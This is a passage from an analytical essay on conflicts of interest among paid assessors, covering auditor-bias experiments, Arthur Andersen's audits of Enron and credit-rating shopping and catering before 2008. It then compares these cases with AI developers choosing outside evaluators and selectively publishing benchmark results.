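Small concessions can also grow into large ones. Researchers have proposed the following sequence as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, not as a finding from the records of the case. In the first year, the auditor allows a practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would raise the question of why the auditor accepted the earlier version. In the third year, the auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping that the client will correct the problems before the next audit. By the fourth, both sides are hiding what they have done. This can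 happen without anyone deciding at the outset to commit fraud.

Part of the Enron case does not fit well with the idea of an unconscious slide into bias. Andersen's Professional Standards Group, an internal group of experts whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, made recommendations about Enron's accounts, and senior people at the firm overruled them. So the firm had a warning, whatever the auditors on the account believed. Sincere bias in the early years can easily be followed by deliberate calculation once there is something to hide.

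The timing of rewards and penalties matters under both accounts. An auditor who objects is certain to anger the client immediately and may lose the fee, while the penalty for going along with the client is uncertain and may be years away. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues point out that people tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a sure one. A heavier fine increases the possible loss but does not make it come sooner.

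If bias is mostly unconscious, outsiders can learn little from sincere assurances. In 2000, a representative of the accounting profession told the SEC, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He may well have believed it. At the same hearings, the commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove an audit was corrupt, but an auditor who never intended to deceive would not have written one. The industry replied that nobody had shown that consulting work had compromised a single audit. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues compare proving this for a particular audit to proving that smoking caused a particular patient's lung cancer.

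Trials also have difficulty establishing motive. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an early argument in MIT Sloan Management Review that auditors are unconsciously biased, opens with the discount drugstore chain Phar-Mor, which went bankrupt in 1992. Its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, had missed $985 million of overstated earnings over three years, and a jury found the firm liable to investors for fraud. The size of the error shows that the audits failed, but not whether the auditors ignored the signs or failed to recognise them.

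The theory of moral seduction is hard to refute with cases like these. If auditors admit to bending the rules, that looks like deliberate corruption, and if they deny it, the denial fits the theory. Experiments are a better test because researchers can change whom someone works for while keeping the facts the same.

### Experiments on auditors and role-players

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) reported three such experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. The first involved 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, with five years' experience on average, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor who was considering investing in it. Everyone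 then said whether the company's accounting was acceptable and what the right figures would be.

Auditors who imagined working for the company accepted its accounting 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant. The first group's own figures also favoured the company slightly more, but not significantly. It made no difference whether the auditors judged the company's figures before or after working out their own, so the experiment does not support the idea that approving a figure is easier than proposing one.

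An effect of eight percentage points is notable because the auditors had reason to guard against bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse. But the cases had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show which group was biased. Some of the gap may come from auditors being more cautious on behalf of an investor who stood to lose from inflated accounts.

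In the other two experiments, the researchers tried to find out what causes the bias. Each experiment had 112 participants, mostly in their twenties, recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers in Pittsburgh. In each group of four, two people played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, E-Settle, and the other two were their agents. The agents first advised their clients on the company's value, then gave the researchers a private estimate that they knew should be impartial. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate came within $3 million of that.

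The agents' private estimates leaned towards their clients even though they could earn money for accuracy. In the second experiment, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought they had shifted their estimates by about $0.1 million, but they were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

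The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a flat $9, others a share of the client's gains, and others a small fee plus whatever future business the client chose to give them. This changed what agents told their clients but had no significant effect on the agents' private estimates. Agents on a flat fee favoured their clients even though they had no financial reason to. In the third experiment, every agent received the flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agent and client knew each other. Sellers' agents again gave much higher estimates than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

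If these results carry over to real assessments, a promise that the fee does not depend on the verdict, such as the one OpenAI makes to its outside testers, removes one source of pressure but not the pressure that comes from knowing whom the assessor is working for. The finding that pay made no difference is less secure than the finding that the role did. Each experiment had 56 agents, about nine in each of six combinations of role and condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or friendship.

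The participants in the second and third experiments were also poor stand-ins for auditors. They had no training, no professional rules and no colleagues checking their work, and their task was to help one side in a negotiation, which an auditor is not supposed to do. Nobody in any of the experiments risked a lawsuit or a ruined career. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this last gap, but doubt that distant penalties exactly offset immediate pressures. The experiments do show that simply being on someone's side can shift a judgment that a person is trying to make impartially. Measuring the size of the effect in working life requires evidence from real assessments, such as those in the field experiment in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who chose and paid environmental auditors.

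### Dependence on one large client

The pressure to be lenient should be greatest where one client matters most, so large clients provide a test outside the laboratory. Honesty was more profitable for the firm with twenty other clients when the client asking for a favour was worth $10 million. If that client is worth $40 million, leniency is worth $12 million against an expected loss of $5 million, so leniency becomes more profitable.

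The incentive to be lenient can also differ between a firm and its partners. An audit firm may barely notice the loss of one client, but the partner in charge of that account may have built a career on it. If leniency brings the same 30-point fall in the chance of losing the client and the same 5 per cent chance of exposure, it is a bad bet for the partner only if exposure would bring a personal loss of more than six times what the account is worth to him or her. A large firm can therefore have good reason to be strict when one of its partners or local offices has good reason to be lenient. Much then depends on whom the partner answers to. In a 1996 study that Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman cite, auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm.

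Statistical studies have had trouble finding the expected effect. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues review research suggesting that people see well-known audit firms as more independent, but studies in 1980 and 1985 found no effect of the audit firm's size. They conclude that there is only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire harms audits. Firm size is a rough measure of dependence, because a partner in a large firm may still depend heavily on one client. A large client increases the reward for leniency, but it may also attract more attention from investors and regulators, which raises the chance of exposure. If these two effects roughly cancel out, researchers will find no effect even though the pressure is real.

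*Auditor independence and client economic power* (Windsor and Kavanagh, 2012) uses qualitative evidence to study how auditors experience this pressure. It treats decisions about independence as personal dealings that involve both emotions and moral reasoning. Such studies can describe what it is like to face a powerful client, but not how often auditors give in to one.

The evidence from credit ratings points more clearly towards leniency. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that S&P's grades rose mainly for bonds likely to bring higher fees. Bolton and colleagues cite a 2009 study by He, Qian and Strahan, which found that agencies rated the structured products of large issuers more favourably. That result alone could mean that large issuers sold safer securities, but agencies also had good reason to fear losing them as clients. In 2008, the SEC examined a sample of securities backed by subprime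 mortgages and found that 12 arrangers, the firms that put the deals together, accounted for 80 per cent of the business. Any of them could take its next deal to a rival agency.

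## Choosing the most lenient assessor: credit ratings before 2008

An arranger that disliked one agency's opinion of a mortgage security could ask another agency. Shopping means seeking several opinions, or the most lenient assessor, and using only the favourable result. An issuer can shop even when every agency applies its usual standards in good faith, because the issuer chooses among them. Catering is when an agency loosens its standards to win or keep the work.

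Shopping and catering often go together. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang point out in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013) that agencies give way to pressure only where issuers can shop. But a rule that works against one may do little about the other. If issuers had to publish every opinion they received, investors could allow for shopping among honest opinions, but the rule would not help much against catering, because all the published opinions might already be too generous.

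### The best of several honest opinions

Suppose each agency's score for a bond is right on average but contains a random error, and the errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. An issuer that asks one agency gets the true score on average, but one that asks two and publishes the higher score gets, on average, a score above the true one.

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If both scores are honest, their average is unbiased, so all the inflation comes from the gap. When the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the average gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations, so the higher score is inflated by about 0.56 standard deviations on average. For the best of three scores, the inflation is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 standard deviations. It keeps growing with the number of opinions, but more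 and more slowly.

The effect at a pass mark can be larger than these averages suggest. If a bond's true quality lies one standard deviation below the line for AAA, a single honest agency will wrongly rate it AAA 16 per cent of the time. With three such agencies, at least one will do so 40 per cent of the time.

| Honest opinions sought | Average inflation of the best one, in standard deviations | Chance that the substandard bond gets at least one AAA |
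|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |

Real agencies use similar data and methods, so their errors tend to move together, which reduces the gain from shopping. If the correlation between two agencies' errors is 0.75, the inflation from asking both falls by half, to 0.28. Investors can also subtract the expected inflation if they know how many opinions the issuer sought. Honest shopping misleads them only when that number is hidden or they ignore it.

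*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) uses ratings shopping to explain why ratings failed when they did. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and until shortly before the crisis upgrades were more common than downgrades. If payment and shopping were to blame, something must have kept them harmless for thirty years. Skreta and Veldkamp's explanation was that assets had become more complex.

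In one model of ratings shopping, each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value. The issuer sees the forecasts and decides which to disclose, and investors take the disclosed ones at face value. When the asset is simple, the forecasts are nearly the same, so the issuer gains little from getting a second one. When the asset is complex, the forecasts vary more, and the highest one tends to be further above the asset's true value.

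Larger rating errors can make it worthwhile for issuers to shop for ratings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one step on the rating scale is worth $100,000 to an issuer and a second opinion costs $50,000. If the agencies' typical error on an ordinary bond is a fifth of a step, a second opinion raises the best rating by 0.56 × 0.2, or 0.11 of a step, on average. That is worth about $11,000, so the issuer doesn't buy it. If the typical error on a complicated mortgage security is two steps, the second opinion raises the best rating by 1.13 steps, worth $113,000, so the issuer buys it and publishes the higher rating. Published ratings of complicated securities are then too high, even though no agency has lowered its standards.

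The model also implies that adding agencies makes the bias worse, because issuers then have more opinions to choose from. Its weak point is the assumption that investors trust the ratings. Professional buyers of mortgage securities knew that issuers could shop for ratings, and if they had all allowed for this, inflated ratings would not have misled them.

### How agencies rated mortgage securities

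To make a mortgage security, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The top tranche was paid first, and the bottom one absorbed the first losses. If a $1 billion pool had $200 million of lower tranches, the top tranche lost money only if the pool lost more than $200 million. The rating agency's main decision was how large the lower tranches had to be before it would rate the top one AAA. The bank wanted them to be small so that it could sell more of the pool as AAA tranches, which sold for the highest prices.

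The lower tranches were harder to sell, and banks often pooled them again into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), whose top tranches also received AAA ratings. The safety of a CDO depends heavily on whether its assets default together. Suppose a pool holds two assets, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if both default. The chance of a loss is 1 per cent if the defaults are independent, but 10 per cent if the assets always default together. Analysts had little history from which to estimate the correlation between defaults, so they had to assume a figure.

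Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, described how a CDO got its rating. The bankers who designed the deal had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. The bank sent an outline to the agency's business manager, who passed it to an analytical manager, and the business and analytical groups decided together whether to take the deal. The analyst usually worked from projected assets, because the bank had not finished buying them, and discussed the assumptions with the bank. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency.

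Agencies therefore earned most of their money only if the deal closed with their rating on it. Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive whom Skreta and Veldkamp quote, said banks pay only if the agency "delivers the desired rating". According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee report from April 2011, S&P generally charged between $40,000 and $135,000 to rate a mortgage security and up to $750,000 to rate a CDO.

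Former Moody's managers described this pressure to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Eric Kolchinsky, who had led the team rating CDOs of asset-backed securities, said he had been able to refuse only one "particularly questionable deal". The banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt, another former manager, said that underwriters readily threatened to drop an agency from a deal to gain leverage in any dispute.

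The Senate subcommittee found evidence of similar pressure in the agencies' documents. In a 2004 email, an S&P employee gave the "ongoing threat of losing deals" as the reason for a meeting about adjusting the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets. The subcommittee also reported that the agencies later cut more than 90 per cent of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007 to junk (below investment grade).

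The emails show that staff discussed market share and rating criteria together, which the agencies' rules were supposed to prevent, but they are weaker evidence of how much this changed ratings. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that an SEC examination had found no evidence that the firm had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct based on the documents, since the examiners had reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. Griffin and Tang looked for evidence in the ratings instead.

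### AAA beyond the model

Griffin and Tang collected data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, all rated by one agency, which a later paper identifies as S&P. For each CDO, they compared the share that the agency's model would allow to be rated AAA with the share that the agency rated AAA. They called the difference an adjustment. If the agency had always followed its model, every adjustment would have been zero.

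Of the agency's adjustments to the model's AAA share, 84 per cent were positive. On average the agency added 12.1 percentage points of AAA, or $121 million on a $1 billion deal. The correlation between the model's AAA share and the actual one was only 0.49. The biggest adjustments went to the deals where the model allowed the least AAA. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model allowed 42.6 per cent AAA and the agency added 26.8 points, for a total of 69.4 per cent. In the top fifth, the model allowed about 85 per cent and the agency added almost nothing. Deals with very different model results therefore ended up with AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

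Analysts may have a legitimate reason for an adjustment if they know something that the model leaves out, such as the skill of the CDO's manager or an insurance policy on the notes. Griffin and Tang tested manager experience, insurance and several other protections, and found that none explained the pattern. The more AAA the agency had added at issue, the more it downgraded the CDO by July 2009, whereas adjustments based on good private information should have led to fewer downgrades.

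The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Of the CDOs with AAA tranches that closed before April 2007, only 1.4 per cent met the agency's stated default standard for that grade, and 92.4 per cent met only the standard for AA, one grade lower. Around 1 April 2007, most new CDOs began to meet the AAA standard exactly. In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had applied both its model and its AAA standard, the AAA tranches would have averaged a BBB rating, and that the difference was worth about $86 billion across the sample. The version they published in 2012 under the same title has the same central finding, that one top agency often went beyond its model and that CDOs with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades.

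These results show that the ratings were more generous than the model implied, but not that competition was the cause. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang tested that directly by comparing S&P with Moody's. If issuers were shopping among agencies that kept to their standards, securities rated AAA by both should have been safer than those with a single AAA rating, because they had passed two tests. If the agencies were catering to issuers by loosening their standards, a second AAA rating would not indicate a safer security.

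"Rating Shopping or Catering?" (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examines 2,790 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) from 1997 to 2007. Among AAA tranches rated by Moody's or S&P, 84.7 per cent of the money was in tranches rated by both, and the two agencies nearly always agreed. Investors accepted lower yields on tranches with two ratings, apparently believing that a second opinion made them safer, but those tranches defaulted more often than tranches with one rating.

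The researchers had both agencies' assumptions for 716 of the CDOs, and these differed widely despite the identical AAA ratings. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30.3 per cent on average, and their estimates of correlation by 57.2 per cent. When Moody's model allowed 10 per cent more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its result upwards by about 7 per cent. When S&P's model allowed 10 per cent more, Moody's adjusted upwards by about 3.5 per cent. The agencies did not discuss their results with each other, but a banker could selectively tell each one what the other was thinking.

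After the crisis began, S&P made larger downgrades to CDOs whose assets it had originally judged riskier than Moody's had, and the same was true of Moody's where it had been the more pessimistic. This is the best statistical evidence for catering, because it suggests that each agency set aside its own view to match a rival. But Griffin and colleagues call their regressions only an approximation of how the agencies interacted, and S&P's adjustments could partly reflect information that neither model used.

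*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found the opposite on the number of ratings. Agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches with only one rating, as one would expect if issuers shopped for ratings, and tranches rated by S&P alone did worse than those rated by Moody's or Fitch alone. The paper's data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, which may explain the difference. More than 80 per cent of its tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping could not explain most of the collapse even if it explained the bad results among the rest.

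### Competition and large clients

Corporate bonds are simpler assets on which to test the effects of payment and competition. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's grades rose after it switched to charging issuers. Shopping cannot explain the rise, because they compared two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. They thought issuers had gained bargaining power. The average rise saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. That would make it well worth pressuring an agency, though the amount is small compared with the errors in CDO ratings.

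Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened as Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival of Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, rail and road transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore check whether Moody's and S&P rated differently in the industries where Fitch had grown most.

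S&P's and Moody's ratings rose as Fitch's market share grew, and they moved less closely with bond yields, which reflect the market's estimate of risk. S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

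Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where companies were already hard to rate. Becker and Milbourn checked whether accounting ratios also predicted default less well in those industries, and found that they did not. As a further check, they predicted Fitch's later share from its 1995 position alone, so that events in the 2000s could not have influenced the measure. Ratings shopping was an unlikely cause, since Moody's and S&P rated practically every corporate bond that Fitch did. They thought reputation was a better explanation, since a new rival reduces the future profits that a good name protects.

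Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disagreed. Once they controlled for unrecorded differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. If they are right, those differences, rather than competition from Fitch, explain the earlier result. The evidence on countries' credit ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports that between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share and lower after DBRS, a smaller Canadian agency, did. More competition among agencies therefore does not reliably prevent generous ratings and may make them more generous, but the size of the effect for ordinary bonds is in doubt.

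Shopping does appear in corporate bonds when one more rating can carry a bond over an important threshold. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers' widely used bond index classified a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. After that, it used the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings. If one of the first two agencies rated a bond just above investment grade and the other just below, a favourable Fitch rating now made it investment grade. An unfavourable one left it as junk, so the issuer risked only Fitch's fee. Griffin and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann that found signs of shopping near this boundary.

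He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, compared the yields and later prices of mortgage-backed tranches that had the same ratings but came from large or small issuers. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, buyers demanded higher yields on the large issuers' tranches, and those tranches later lost more value. The same rating was apparently less reliable when a large client had paid for it, and investors partly knew this.

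This is hard to reconcile with any account that assumes investors trusted ratings completely. But Griffin and colleagues found that CDO yields did not reflect the agencies' adjustments and disagreements. One reason for the difference may be that any buyer could see who had issued a security, while few could see the agency's model results.

### How much honest error explains

The agencies said they had been wrong about housing, along with nearly everyone else. S&P's president told Congress that virtually no one had foreseen the events. Market prices give this some support. Griffin and Tang cite research showing that between 2003 and 2005 investors priced a large index of corporate credit as if losses of 35 per cent would occur once in 763 years, so people with their own money at stake were also very confident. *Credit Rating Crisis* likewise puts much of the blame on models that did not allow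 for a slump across the whole economy, in which many borrowers default at once.

Ratings also remained partly informative through the crisis. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) found that, over ten years, higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. The think tank concluded that the issuer-pays model gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives it considered.

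Most users need more than a correct ranking of securities, however. If 20 per cent of AAA tranches default, 60 per cent of BBB tranches and 90 per cent of BB tranches, the order is right, but an insurer that has set aside almost no capital against its AAA tranches still cannot cover its losses. A small error in the same direction on every rating also leaves the order unchanged. Ratings that regulators should not rely on may still serve investors who mainly need to compare bonds.

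It can also be hard to tell honest error from a wish to please clients. Frank Raiter, who had run mortgage ratings at S&P, testified that the firm had developed a better model from a much larger set of loans but had not put it into use. He thought management saw little profit in the expense. An analyst could sincerely believe every rating the old model produced, even if the firm had kept that model for commercial reasons.

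The same three agencies, paid in the same way, did much better with corporate bonds. Research discussed earlier found that issuer payment made corporate ratings more accurate, and Griffin and Tang cite a 2009 study by Cheng and Neamtiu that found further improvement after 2002. Corporate bonds had a long default record, and no small group of arrangers controlled the business. Griffin and colleagues cite work showing that ratings were more inflated for the types of security that earned agencies more.

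Error probably contributed more to the collapse than conflicts of interest did. The average AAA tranche in Griffin and Tang's sample was 12.1 points larger than the agency's own model justified. That was a serious overstatement, but the thicker cushion under a smaller tranche would probably not have saved securities that lost nearly everything. But shared mistakes about housing do not explain why S&P's adjustments followed Moody's assumptions, or why the two agencies gave the same grade when their correlation estimates differed by more than half. That disagreement alone should have warned them that an AAA grade implied too much certainty, but competition for deals gave them a reason not to act on the warning.

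### Rules aimed at shopping

The earliest remedy was a June 2008 agreement between the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Under it, arrangers would pay the agencies for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities whether or not they used the resulting rating, and the agencies would publish information about the deals they had reviewed. An agency would then be paid even if it refused to give the rating an arranger wanted, and investors would know which agencies had reviewed a deal without rating it. By then the market for new subprime securities had almost vanished, so the agreement applied to few deals.

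The SEC then tried to make honest second opinions easier. Its 2009 changes to Rule 17g-5, in force from June 2010, require the arranger of a structured security to share the information it gives its hired agency with other registered agencies through a protected website. A rival can then publish an unsolicited rating, so an agency that relaxes its standards risks being contradicted immediately. To stop agencies from using the information without issuing ratings, the SEC required any agency that looked at ten or more securities in a year to rate at least a tenth of them.

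Rule 17g-5 gave agencies access to information that had been secret, but few have used it to publish full ratings. An agency that does so bears the cost without being paid, and if it embarrasses an arranger, it may not get that arranger's next deal. Other parts of the rule address catering more directly by forbidding an agency to rate a structured security it helped design or to let the people who determine ratings negotiate fees.

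Rule 17g-7, which the SEC adopted in 2011, requires rating agencies to disclose the legal promises behind an asset-backed security and how they differ from those in similar deals. In 2014 the SEC added a form that accompanies each rating and sets out the main assumptions, the data the agency used, and their limits. Griffin and colleagues had asked for almost the same disclosures in 2013, though they also wanted agencies to reveal each discretionary change to a model's result. The form can expose a doubtful assumption, but it doesn't cover opinions that the issuer sought and never used. In October 2009 the SEC proposed requiring issuers to disclose preliminary ratings, which would have revealed ratings shopping, but it never adopted the proposal.

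Evidence on whether the rules worked is thin. Owlett (2016), a student thesis, repeated part of Griffin and colleagues' analysis with CDOs issued after the crisis. Far more of these CDOs had a single rating than before the crisis, and the agencies disagreed less about AAA. Tranches with two ratings now suffered fewer downgrades than those with one, as we would expect if agencies applied their standards honestly. Owlett also suspected that issuers had begun shopping for ratings in informal conversations, before making any formal request that might leave a record. The assets inside CDOs and other conditions also changed after 2008, so the thesis cannot show that the rules caused these differences. For countries' ratings, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that greater regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

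At least one large agency kept easing its standards to win business after the rules took effect. In July 2011 S&P withdrew its ratings from a commercial mortgage deal at the last moment because of doubts about its own method, and arrangers stopped hiring it for such deals. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), found that after this damage to its reputation S&P issued more generous ratings than its competitors and regained market share. In 2015 S&P paid about $77 million to settle charges by the SEC and two states over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities.

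### Whether AI developers can shop

An AI developer could approach several evaluators and give access to the most lenient. Developers can choose their evaluators, as Anthropic did when it turned away a British public institute and gave access to METR. METR later publicly expressed doubts about the company's early warning threshold, so this choice is not evidence of shopping for leniency.

Shopping among evaluators is also harder than shopping among rating agencies was. There are few evaluators, they don't share a scale like AAA to BB, and each new one needs a contract, secure access and staff time. Banks could run the agencies' software before asking for a rating, but a developer usually can't predict what an outside investigation will conclude. A rating agency could lose most of its fee by refusing to give the grade a bank wanted, while OpenAI's testers, on the company's stated terms, risk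 losing only future work and access.

Catering to clients would be harder to detect in AI evaluation than in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang could measure it because S&P had a formal model and a published default standard, and because later defaults showed which judgments were wrong. If an AI evaluator loosened its standard for acceptable risk, there would be no comparable evidence unless it had published its threshold before testing began.

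A developer can shop among tests without involving any outside evaluator. If two companies run the same 20 tests on equally good models, chance alone will put each model ahead on about ten. Each company can then publish only the results in which its own model wins, all of them true. Well-known tests offer some protection because readers may notice when one is missing, whereas investors could not notice a missing rating if they didn't know the issuer had sought it.

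The best-documented case of selection among model versions concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that developers often advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), a study of about two million of these comparisons, reported that a few large developers had tested many versions privately and could then publish only the best version's score. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

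To test the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, and the copies finished 17 points apart. If all 27 of Meta's versions had been equally good, the best would have scored about two standard deviations above their true level by chance alone. At launch, Meta also advertised an experimental version tuned for conversation, while the model the public could download ranked far lower, as if an issuer had one bond rated and sold another.

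The site's operators disputed the findings, saying that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and helped developers find out which version people preferred. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models are ranked on the site, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

The operators' point marks the main difference between testing many versions with one assessor and shopping among assessors. An issuer that asks three agencies still has the same bond, so all the gain in its rating comes from error. A developer that tests 27 versions with one assessor may find a better model. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the measurement error has one of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 18 points, and the best of 27 should score about 36 points above average. About 25 of those points reflect a better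 model and 11 are luck. The developer can remove the luck by testing the winner again on fresh votes and publishing the second score, provided that it releases the same version. An issuer can keep a shopped rating from misleading investors only by revealing the other ratings.

Selective publication is more dangerous when evaluators are testing for harm, because the developer then benefits from publishing whichever evaluation found least. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each of three evaluators independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. If all three publish, the chance that the public hears nothing of the danger is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. If the developer can choose which one report appears, it can hide the danger whenever at least one evaluator misses it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent, even though the evaluators are just as honest and skilled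 as before.

OpenAI's right to approve its testers' publications and Anthropic's lowest level of access would both allow this kind of selection. There is no public evidence that either company has suppressed a bad result in this way, but outsiders would not normally see such suppression. If every evaluation a developer began were publicly listed, readers could at least count the missing reports.

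A stronger measure, modeled on Rule 17g-5, would be to offer other qualified evaluators the same access as the one the developer picked. Rating agencies rarely used the access the rule gave them because nobody paid them for the work. A nonprofit AI evaluator funded by donations might use it more, but developers would have a better reason to resist than arrangers did, since each additional evaluator could leak details of an unreleased model to competitors.

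## Selling other services to the client: auditors before and after Enron

A company can reward a lenient assessor by buying other services from it. American companies bought a lot of other work from their auditors in the 1990s, mostly because they wanted the services. Consulting and similar work made up about an eighth of the largest audit firms' revenue in 1981 and around half by the end of the 1990s.

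Selling other services to a client makes an auditor more dependent on it. In the earlier example, leniency that cut the chance of losing a $10 million client by 30 percentage points was worth $3 million. If the client also buys $15 million of consulting, leniency is worth $7.5 million, while the expected loss from exposure is still $2.5 million. Consulting also makes it easier for the client to put pressure on the auditor, because a listed company has to announce that it has dismissed its auditor but can stop buying advice without telling anyone.

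Self-review is a separate problem from dependence on fees. An auditor that designs a client's accounting system or advises on how to structure a deal later has to judge its own work, and objecting would mean telling the client that it paid for bad advice. This can happen even when the contract is too small to matter to the firm's income, so limiting fees does little to prevent it. Banning a few kinds of service may still leave the firm dependent on the client for income.

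Audit firms replied that the extra work made them better auditors, because a firm that has installed a client's stock-control system knows where the errors are likely to be. If they were right, banning this work would deprive auditors of useful knowledge as well as reduce the temptation to go easy on clients.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Andersen audited Enron from 1985, when two gas pipeline companies merged to form it. In the 1990s Andersen also took over much of Enron's internal audit, the checks a company normally runs on itself. When the SEC proposed limits on auditors' consulting in 2000, Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, wrote to the SEC's chairman to defend having Andersen do both. For that year Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, or about $1 million a week.

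Much of Enron's misleading accounting used separate entities to hold debts and doubtful investments. Under the rules of the time, a company could leave such an entity out of its accounts if independent outsiders controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3 per cent of its assets.

In 1997 Enron used an entity called Chewco to buy out a partner in an investment venture. Outsiders were supposed to have put in about $11 million of the $383 million Chewco needed, which just met the 3 per cent test. But Enron had supplied $6.6 million of collateral for the outsiders' money, so less than $5 million was at risk. Chewco and the venture therefore belonged in Enron's accounts, but Enron did not include them until November 2001. These details come from the February 2002 report of a committee of Enron's board led by William Powers, a law school dean.

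Andersen's auditors proposed $51 million in corrections to Enron's 1997 accounts. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway, treating the sum as too small to matter even though Enron's reported profit that year was $105 million. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, later told Congress that the auditors had compared the corrections with Enron's profit in a normal year because its 1997 profit was unusually low.

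In 1999 Enron began dealing with partnerships called LJM, which were run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, so he had an interest on both sides. In 2000 Enron and one of these partnerships created the Raptors, entities that promised to cover Enron's losses if certain investments fell in value. They relied largely on Enron's own shares to do this, so they could not pay if the shares and the investments fell together. According to the Powers committee, the Raptors let Enron leave almost $1 billion of losses out of its results in about a year.

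Andersen advised Enron on these deals as well as auditing it. The Powers committee found that Andersen had billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on LJM and Chewco alone, on top of its regular audit fees. Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's Professional Standards Group, objected to the accounting for an LJM deal in December 1999. Senior people at the firm overruled his advice.

On 5 February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email written the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and Enron's reliance on complicated deals. They also thought that fees might reach $100 million a year, and the amount did not trouble them as long as the nature of the services was acceptable. They kept the client. The following month, after Enron complained about Bass, Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

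Enron announced a large quarterly loss on 16 October 2001 and reduced its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Most of the reduction corrected a basic error. Enron had recorded new equity when it issued shares in exchange for promises of payment. On 23 October David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account, had his staff begin destroying Enron documents, although the SEC had already started asking questions. In November Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

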